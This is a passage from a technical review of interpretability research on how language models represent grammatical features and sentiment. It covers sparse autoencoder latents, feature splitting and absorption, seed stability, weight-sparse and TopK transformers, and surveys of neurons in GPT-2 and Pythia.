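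| Feature | More prominent at 10 | Random latents at 10 | Less prominent at 0 | Random latents at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Removing a selected latent for past tense had barely more effect than removing a random one. The team suspects that several latents control each feature together. But changing up to four latents at once in one layer, for politeness and for similes, hardly increased the advantage over random latents. If other latents compensate, they may be in other layers.

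### Plural latents and the missing singular

The evidence for number is clearer because Solinsky and Pakhomov tested whether latents on the subject noun change the verb that follows. They measured the model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs, because using only "is" and "are" would have confused number with the progressive, as in "is walking", and using "has" and "have" would have confused it with the perfect. They then swapped a latent's value between sentences such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park".

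Their measure of a latent's strength is the share of the difference in preference between the two sentences that swapping its value produces. For example, the preference might be −1 for the plural sentence and 1 for the singular one. If giving one latent in the plural sentence its value from the singular sentence moves the preference to 0.2, the latent's strength is (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6. The table covers latents in the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. It gives the number of latents with a strength above 0.2 and the range of the strongest latent's strength across three sentence patterns.

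| Model | Latents per pattern | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7–8 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.19–0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–3 | 0.47–1.10 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2–3 | 0.33–0.88 | 0.67–0.96 |

All but one of these latents had high activation on plural nouns and low activation on singular ones. The exception was a singular latent in Llama, in one sentence pattern. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. They compare this with human languages, which often add an ending for the plural and leave the singular bare. In Pythia, a latent that favours singular verbs is active unless a plural noun suppresses it.

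The interpretation is plausible, but the autoencoder itself could produce some of the same pattern. A sparse code needs one fewer latent if its constant term covers the more common value and a latent marks only departures from it. The autoencoder could then learn a latent for plural and none for singular, even if the model represents the two symmetrically.

Removing the plural could also have a stronger effect because Pythia needs several plural latents together to produce a plural verb. Removing one latent would then have a large effect, and adding one would have a small one. This would also fit Llama, which has fewer plural latents and where adding one has a stronger effect. It fits Gemma less well, because removing the plural is more effective there even though one latent dominates.

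Pythia's latents divide plural nouns by meaning. One activates most strongly on words for people, such as "women" and "farmers", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third on words for art, religion and communication. In one sentence pattern, the strengths of all eight latents add up to about 3.6 times the full difference between singular and plural, so their effects must overlap heavily. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the autoencoders split some features that should have had a single latent.

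One of their failed candidates, a latent in a later MLP, strongly promoted plural verbs when they raised its value. But in ordinary sentences like "The man that the dogs see", it followed the number of "dogs" rather than "man". A researcher who only steered the latent would have wrongly concluded that the model uses it for agreement with the subject. They therefore also checked that a latent's normal values differ between contexts where it should be active and contexts where it shouldn't.

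### Why sentiment needs more than one latent

There is less evidence on sentiment latents than on grammatical ones. The work of Mueller and colleagues is the closest match to the grammatical studies. Their probes generally needed about ten latents for a feature such as tense or sentiment.

The design of an autoencoder makes a single sentiment latent unlikely. The directions that Tigges and colleagues found run from negative to positive, but a latent can't go below zero. An autoencoder that represents both ends therefore needs one latent for positive sentiment and another for negative, or one latent and a constant that represents the other end by default. Brinkmann and colleagues note that autoencoders are best suited to features that are either present or absent. Sentiment comes in degrees and varies with tone, which also makes a split into several latents more likely.

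Researchers working on controlling models already assume that several latents are involved. *SAE-SSV* (2025) uses linear probes to select latents relevant to a task, then learns a combined change to all of them, with an added term to keep the text fluent. If such a method changes the sentiment of a text, this shows that the combined change works, but it doesn't identify a sentiment latent.

### Splitting and absorption

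The counts for tense, number and sentiment can't be compared directly, because the studies stopped counting for different reasons.

| Feature and model | Latents | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, number or gender, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B | 32 per language | a cut-off fixed in advance |
| Tense, number or gender in translation, Llama 3 8B | 1 | enough to change many outputs |
| Past, present and future, Llama 3.1 8B | 6, 11 and 24 | improved choices on a small test |
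| Past tense, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | tested one at a time, with weak effects |
| Plural, Pythia-70M | 7–8 | each changes the verb by itself |
| Plural, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B | 1–3 | each changes the verb by itself |
| Tense or sentiment, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B | about 10 | accuracy stops rising |

The numbers of latents are much smaller than the size of the autoencoders, but rarely one. Part of the reason is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents take the place of a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder with one latent for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. Larger autoencoders split features more because they have room for narrower latents. Gurnee and colleagues also suspected feature splitting among the neurons of larger models.

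Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent does not activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower latent activates on them instead. In *Tree SAE*'s example, a latent for female names activates on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a result by Chanin and colleagues that explains why training encourages this. Suppose a model represents past tense by a direction w₁ and the word "was" by a perpendicular direction w₂, both of length 1. Every "was" is also past tense, so the activation is w₁ for "walked" and w₁ + w₂ for "was". The autoencoder can represent "was" in two ways:

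| Code for "was" | Active latents | L1 penalty | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense latent and "was" latent | 2 | 2λ | exact |
| One latent for both, along w₁ + w₂ | 1 | 1.41λ | exact |

The second code has a lower sparsity penalty and is just as accurate. The past-tense latent can then stay inactive on "was", although the model represents "was" as past. Training a TopK autoencoder favours a similar code, because the combined latent frees one of the k places for another latent. The sparsity constraint that makes latents specific therefore also keeps them from activating on some examples of their feature.

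An absorbed latent would look very good in a list of examples, since it fires only on past-tense verbs. Its precision would be high, but its recall would be lower because it misses "was", one of the most common past-tense verbs in English. Steering results would also be misleading, because removing the latent would leave the past tense of "was" unchanged.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a comparison of many autoencoders found average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The rates depend on supervised probes to show where the general feature should be active, so they measure disagreement with a human label. An autoencoder can disagree with the label and still describe the model correctly, for example by giving "was" a separate latent when the model itself represents the word as a unit.

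An informal experiment with Pythia-70M suggests that individual words do matter for tense. It used ten pairs of prompts like "While the teacher was talking, the student" and "While the teacher is talking, the student", and measured the model's preference for past over present forms of 123 verbs. Among the most influential latents in the first MLP, two responded specifically to "was" and two to "is". In layer 3, attention carried the tense information from the helping verb to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next verb.

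About 1,000 of some 590,000 latents were enough to recover the model's full preference, which is a sparse set but still many more than one latent. Part of the circuit may follow the simple rule that "was" makes a past-tense verb more likely. A present-tense relative clause between the two halves of the sentence would be a harder test.

### Training the autoencoder again

Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different latents, which is evidence against treating latents as the model's basic units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same level of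 sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and examined which latents reappeared across runs. A latent counted as reappearing if another autoencoder had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the second group was smaller.

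The higher figure doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, since the two studies used different models and autoencoders of very different sizes. For linguistic features, the difference between stable and unstable latents is more useful than either average. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in descriptions of 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones, and stable latents more often tracked syntactic roles and constructions. A general plural latent is therefore more likely to be reproducible than a latent for a fragment such as "alk". Many stable latents still responded to single words or a few near-synonyms.

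Removing stable latents also worsened the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair.

As a group, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. For example, two autoencoders might both represent the plane that contains "past" and "narrative", but one could use those two directions and the other "past narrative" and "past news report". Both would reconstruct the activations well but suggest different lists of features.

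None of the linguistic studies compares its latents across seeds. Causal evidence supports the plural latents in Pythia, but their count of seven or eight and their division into people, objects and the arts could still change with a different seed.

### Probes on latents and ordinary probes

If latents match human features well, a probe trained on them should do better than one trained directly on the model's activations, especially when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks ranged from identifying happy tweets to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

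For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe with an L1 penalty on them. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so that the test results could not influence the choice. They did this with and without latent probes among the options and compared the results.

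With plenty of balanced data, a latent probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including latent probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no average gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, a latent probe did no better than logistic regression. In eight tests where the text changed between training and testing, for instance to another language, latent probes often did worse.

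Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 latents for probes that were easy to interpret and 128 for accuracy, because performance improved with more latents. In detecting the phrase "living room", however, a probe using only the most relevant latent coped better with a change of language than one using eight. The other latents included one for materials used in scientific experiments, which presumably matched the training sentences by accident. But recognising politicians in altered text seemed to need all eight.

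An ordinary probe can use every dimension, so its success doesn't show that the model's own units are more specific than latents. But the study does rule out the argument that latents must be the right units because they make features easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite work in which latents separated geographical facts less well than neurons did. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give equally sparse circuits for agreement, which is another reason not to assume that latents are always better.

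### Newer designs

Supporters of autoencoders have responded by using latents differently and by changing how autoencoders are trained. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that simpler methods, such as adding the difference between two average activations, steer models better than latents do. *Steering LLMs?* argues instead that autoencoders can outperform these methods. Better steering would make latents more useful, but it wouldn't show whether a feature corresponds to one latent or several.

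Several designs address splitting and absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders train a series of nested dictionaries, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. A general past-tense latent in the first group therefore has to fire on "was" even if the last group contains a latent specialised for that word, because otherwise the small dictionary would reconstruct "was" badly. *Tree SAE* also aims to learn general and specific latents together, as a hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a penalty for spreading one feature over several latents.

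*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the order of the text. A standard autoencoder treats each token's activation separately, although neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and tone, and often a narrative tense. Using that continuity could help more with sentiment, which spans whole passages, than with the tense of a single verb.

To make latents depend less on the random seed, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and used those that recurred most often to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one and remained competitive on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders. However, the training made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

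The most direct test so far of a newer autoencoder design on grammar gave a discouraging result. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is meant to keep general latents from splitting, and still found seven or eight plural latents in Pythia's embeddings.

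## Language models trained to be sparse

Some researchers have built the sparsity constraint into the language model itself and studied the neurons that form, because even a latent that tracks plurals perfectly would not show whether the model itself has a plural neuron. They limit either the activations, so that few neurons are active on any token, or the weights, so that each neuron has few connections.

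### Making neurons compete

In 2022, a team at Anthropic tried this by changing the nonlinearity in the MLP. An ordinary nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ⱼ = xⱼ · exp(xⱼ) / Σₘ exp(xₘ)

Here xⱼ is the input to neuron j. It is multiplied by a softmax factor between 0 and 1, and these factors add up to 1 across all the neurons. A neuron with a much larger input than the others keeps most of it, while the other neurons' inputs are scaled down towards zero.

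Suppose a layer has four neurons, and past tense produces an input vector of length 2. If past tense has its own neuron, (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of the length. If it is spread evenly across all four, (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps only 25%. The rest of the model therefore receives a stronger signal from features that have their own neuron.

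The new nonlinearity made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The theory of superposition predicts this kind of loss in performance, because features that can't share neurons have to be dropped. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activation vector to a standard size, recovered almost all of the loss, so that the models performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size.

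To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 random neurons from each of ten models, five ordinary and five with the new nonlinearity. Team members spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. With the new nonlinearity, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. The difference in the largest model is about five neurons out of 60 and could easily be chance.

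Some of the neurons responded to linguistic features. Three different neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

The LayerNorm that restored performance also allowed features to remain spread over many neurons. When a feature such as past tense is spread this way, the nonlinearity makes all its activations small, but LayerNorm scales them up again before they reach the rest of the model. One member of the team checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand. After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues considered the effect too striking to dismiss.

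They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weaker ones. Many neurons in the toy networks also had one main feature and several weaker ones. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that more neurons had a clear main feature, but weak evidence that more were monosemantic.

### Keeping most weights at zero

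Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of nonzero weights instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The matrices started out dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell steadily over roughly the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set the smallest three quarters of the activations to zero at most points in the model.

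A language model with few nonzero weights should use few neurons to represent each feature. Suppose one neuron detects past tense and a later neuron uses that information. Passing it through one dimension of the residual stream takes two nonzero weights, one to write it and one to read it, while passing it through ten dimensions takes twenty. Training that limits the number of nonzero weights therefore favours using a single dimension.

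The constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it otherwise mostly lacks. The axes now matter because rotating the stream would make the sparse weight matrices dense. The main objection to counting tense dimensions in BERT is therefore much weaker for these models.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. At equal overall loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model.

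Matching quotation marks resembles subject–verb agreement, because the model has to carry a two-valued feature from one position to another. One neuron in the first MLP activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The two neurons and the attention channels they use have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

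One unit that holds the result is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even across the full range of training text. It nearly fits the first two meanings of "localised", prediction and specificity. But Gao and colleagues chose it as an especially clean example. In harder tasks, they still found concepts spread over several units that also did other things, though this happened much less than in dense models.

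### What the zeros cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a block save almost no time. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about this line of work, the extra computation lets researchers be certain that each unit interacts with only a few others.

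In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. However, Gao and colleagues have not found a good way to scale this approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to train leading models this way.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to study a dense one. For an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model to match it, along with maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. So the dense model represents the type of mark too. But the translated change affects many of the dense model's dimensions at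 once, and a single unit in the sparse model may not correspond to any single unit in the dense one.

### Gender in models trained on simple stories

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work in English. Drori trained four two-layer transformers, one dense and three sparse, on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories. One task was to continue sentences like "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". Another was to choose the right pronoun when there were two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A third was to choose between a question mark and a full stop.

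For both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at equal task loss. For the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The simplest pronoun circuit needed about ten units. Two of them, both in attention, encoded the name's gender, one for male names and one for female names.

Drori found reasons to doubt that the full model handles this grammatical feature with just two units, as the circuit suggests. The search for a small circuit switches units off until the remaining ones do the task, and this can create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have. In a test similar to a control task for probes, Drori changed the task so that "is" should follow a male name and "when" a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, even though no model trained on stories would have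 learned this rule.

A related problem appeared in the two-name task, where Drori selected circuits using only sentences in which the names had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that followed this rule and got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

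A unit's meaning could also differ between the small circuit and the full model. One unit was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model, so a label based on the circuit alone would have been wrong for the full model.

These failures concern the search for circuits, not sparse training, and may be worse in Drori's version of the search. Drori set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but Drori estimated that a circuit would then have needed about 100 units just to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so their circuits include units that the model does use.

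### Describing when a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits by removing one MLP weight at a time from the full model. They tested whether a short description could predict where in a text the weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
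2. Show the most affected passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short Python functions. A function might return "true" for every token that is a digit.
3. For each function, run the model with the weight active only where the function is true, then with the weight active only where it is false.
4. Keep the function with the best score and test it on new text.

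Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_true and L_false are the losses in the two runs of step 3. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)
inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)
score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. With the weight active only on verbs of speech, the loss is 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. With the weight active everywhere else, the loss is 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, and the description "verbs of speech" accounts for most of the weight's effect.

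A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true of no more than half of all tokens. The second condition is needed because a function that is always true would get a perfect score. A function that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

For the strictest measure, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each function on ten more pieces of text. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its average score passed and was reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

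| Model | Original text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The dense models appear to have a fair number of interpretable weights on the original text, but almost none hold up under repeated testing. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights was stable across pieces of text, compared with 85% to 90% in the sparse models.

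Part of the gap may come from how much each weight affects the loss. Pythia has so many weights that removing any one barely changes the loss, and an effect close to measurement noise is hard to describe. This explanation is less convincing for Drori's models, because the dense one has 1.4 million weights and the sparse ones have a similar number of nonzero weights (0.5 to 1.3 million). In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect were robustly interpretable.

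The order of the four models is more reliable than the percentages. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always did better. The rates also depend on what a short Python function can express. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens.

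This limitation matters for tense and sentiment because most of the successful functions only check whether the current token is on a list. A few check neighbouring tokens, for example whether the previous word ends in "-ed". A weight that responded to past tense could pass if the function listed enough endings and irregular verbs, but one that responded to praise, however it was worded, would probably fail and count as uninterpretable.

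### A neuron for verbs of speech

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also analysed one neuron in Drori's sparse model, number 2461. They measured its activation before the nonlinearity, where it can have large negative values. The activation averages −2.0, but it reaches 3.5 to 3.9 on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered", "said" and "says", and falls as low as −7.2 on "is" and "are".

The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. Removing any of 66 of them had too small an effect to measure. The other 20 fall into five groups:

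| Weights | Where they matter | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speech verbs | "said", "roared", "whispered", "shouted" | 6 |
| Mental verbs | "thought", "believed", "understood" | 3 |
| Modal verbs | "would", "could" | 1 |
| Punctuation | commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Particular words | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action | 3 |

The speech-verb weights raise the neuron's activation, while the mental-verb weights lower it on words that appear in similar places in a story. No group of weights is specific to "is" and "are". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute much of the effect of these two words to the punctuation weights, because in these stories "is" and "are" tend to come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. Some of the labels are tentative. For example, the weight for modal verbs had a recovery of only 0.27, well below the passing threshold.

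The low values on "is" and "are" hardly reach the rest of the model. The nonlinearity, GELU, turns −7 into almost exactly 0 and −2 into about −0.05, so a later layer can barely distinguish "is" from an average word. It leaves 3.7 almost unchanged, so after GELU the neuron is simply active on verbs of speech.

The neuron could still be mistaken for a tense neuron. Stories often use "said" and "whispered", and much of their present tense is "is" and "are" in dialogue. A 1-sparse probe trained to separate past from present verbs might well select this neuron, since its activation is high on many past-tense verbs and low on the most common present-tense ones. But it is also active on "says", and there is no evidence that it is active on "walked". Checking its input weights would reveal the mistake, because they distinguish kinds of verb and not tenses. This check would be much harder in a dense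 model, where each neuron has hundreds or thousands of input weights.

### Eight active neurons per layer

The latest design returns to limiting activations, but with a strict cut-off. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use the TopK rule from autoencoders inside the model's own MLP:

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Their main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each and K = 8, so each layer keeps only its eight largest activations on any token. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models.

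To score interpretability, they sampled 100 neurons and gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that activated each neuron most. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the neuron, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The score is its average accuracy.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
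| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Extra width alone raises the score from 0.565 to 0.667, and the TopK rule adds another 0.2. Because inactive neurons contribute nothing, features can go undetected in fewer places than in the models with softmax linear units. However, the test passages are skewed towards strong activations, so the score is less informative about what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

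The capability cost is visible in the table. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to match the loss of the dense model with 1,024. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss approximately follows

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. Making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels this increase. The formula suggests that sparsity could be affordable in larger models, but all 35 models have five layers and the same training data. Very wide and sparse layers also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons and K = 8, about 23% of them were almost never active.

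Circuits in the main model are small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 96% of its normal probability. The median over 16 such prompts was 12 neurons. These counts are not comparable with the 200 neurons for agreement in Llama, because each circuit here had to work for only one prompt, while the Llama neurons had to work for hundreds of sentences. The model may also contain duplicates of a small circuit. For one prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons reproduced the prediction, but the model kept 90% of the probability without them.

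Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to examine how shared neurons arise. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the input–output behaviour of one sparse layer with 8,192. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense activity. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones, and one mixed words that follow "own", "they", "together" and "upon". If the sparse layer had a past-tense neuron, its closest dense equivalent would be a group of about 20 neurons, each of which also served many other features. But the dense layer was trained only to copy the sparse one, and an ordinary model trained on text might arrange its features differently.

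### The missing tests for tense and sentiment

None of these studies tested tense or sentiment directly. The closest candidate for a sentiment neuron is number 2286 in the first layer of the TopK model, one of 20 neurons that Korznikov and colleagues sampled at random and displayed. It is most active on "good" and "great", and its weakest activations include "fun" and "sure", so its theme is consistent across activation levels. But it is active on only 0.12% of tokens, far too few to track the tone of a passage as the 2017 sentiment unit did. Its output weights don't obviously favour positive words either, since they point towards "mad" and "hiding" and away from "good". A neuron in a later layer is active on "being" in phrases like "being naughty", and favours "angry" and "upset" as the next word.

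The sample contains no neuron for tense, though it includes one for "who" and "whom" and another for "from then on". One experiment suggests that the model partly separates a verb's meaning from its tense. When Korznikov and colleagues set a hunger-related neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" all became less likely.

A direct test would be fairly easy because the TopK models and the weight-sparse Python models are public. The Python models are poorly suited to studying tense, but researchers could run k-sparse probes for tense and sentiment on the TopK models and compare the results with those from dense models trained on the same stories. They would need to choose the test sentences carefully. Children's stories mostly use the past tense for narration and the present tense for dialogue, so a neuron that tracks quotation marks could look like a tense neuron.

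Even a clear result would not show what happens in larger models. Stories for small children contain few of the rare features that should make it hard to give each feature its own neuron. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer may have enough for every important feature in TinyStories but far too few for the people, places and technical terms in general text. Of these designs, only the softmax linear unit has been tested with tens of billions of parameters, and its advantage was smallest at that size.

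## Surveys of whole neuron populations

Korznikov and colleagues sampled neurons at random from their sparse model and asked what each one means. This usually has a much lower success rate than looking for a neuron for a chosen feature, such as tense. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each of 100 grammatical features has its own neuron. A researcher who looks for a neuron for each feature will find one every time, but only 1% of randomly sampled neurons will be grammatical. The rest may respond to several unrelated things or to something that people have no word for.

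The statistics also differ, since 1-sparse probing scores the best neuron out of thousands, while a survey gives an average or a share across neurons. The best single neurons in Pythia have an average F1 of 0.83, but most Pythia neurons could still have no clear meaning.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They took three steps for each neuron:

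1. They showed GPT-4 texts that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and asked for a short description.
2. They gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict the activation at every token of a set of texts. Some of these texts activated the neuron strongly, and others were random.
3. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

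Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for after rescaling. This is 64% for a score of 0.8 and about 2% for a score of 0.15. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives 0.15 as the average score. In announcing the work, OpenAI said that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) found that most of the 1,000 best-described neurons were in the first few layers, where many neurons simply detect a particular word.

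Low scores are partly due to GPT-4's descriptions, which were worse than those people wrote. Its scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. The method worked less well on larger models, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

### Neurons that recur across training seeds

Another way to survey neurons needs no descriptions. If several models with different random starting weights all form a neuron that fires on the same tokens, that neuron is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT2-medium on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then repeated the search with random mixtures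 of neurons in place of real ones:

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among mixtures

A neuron with averages of 0.75 and 0.20 has an excess correlation of 0.55. They called neurons above 0.5 universal, though they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. The subtraction acts as a rotation test, because if the choice of axes didn't matter, real neurons would match no better than mixtures.

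In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT2-small. Model size can't fully explain these differences, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT2-small than to GPT2-medium. The share might still fall as models grow, which would fit OpenAI's lower scores for larger models.

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each respond to one feature. The inputs to other neurons roughly follow a normal distribution, as would a sum of many unrelated influences.

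To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests, with labels from the vocabulary and from a program that tags grammar. Each test measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation a label explains:

variance explained = 1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens with the label, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the activation on tokens with and without it, and σ² is the overall variance. Suppose 10% of tokens are plural nouns, and a neuron's activation averages 2 on them, with a variance of 0.5, and 0 on other tokens, with a variance of 0.1. The overall variance is then 0.5, and the plural label explains 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 72% of the variance.

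The most common universal neurons responded to one word or piece of a word. Others responded to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to topics such as places in Canada. Many responded selectively to plurals, verb forms or negation, and these occurred at all depths. The survey describes no family of sentiment neurons, but this is weak evidence against their existence. Tone is harder to label automatically than plurals are, and the survey reports that its tests left many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

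Universal neurons, which recur across models, often had near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. However, few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights. They may respond alike to a common feature but differently to rare ones, or the model may combine several noisy detectors to get a more reliable one.

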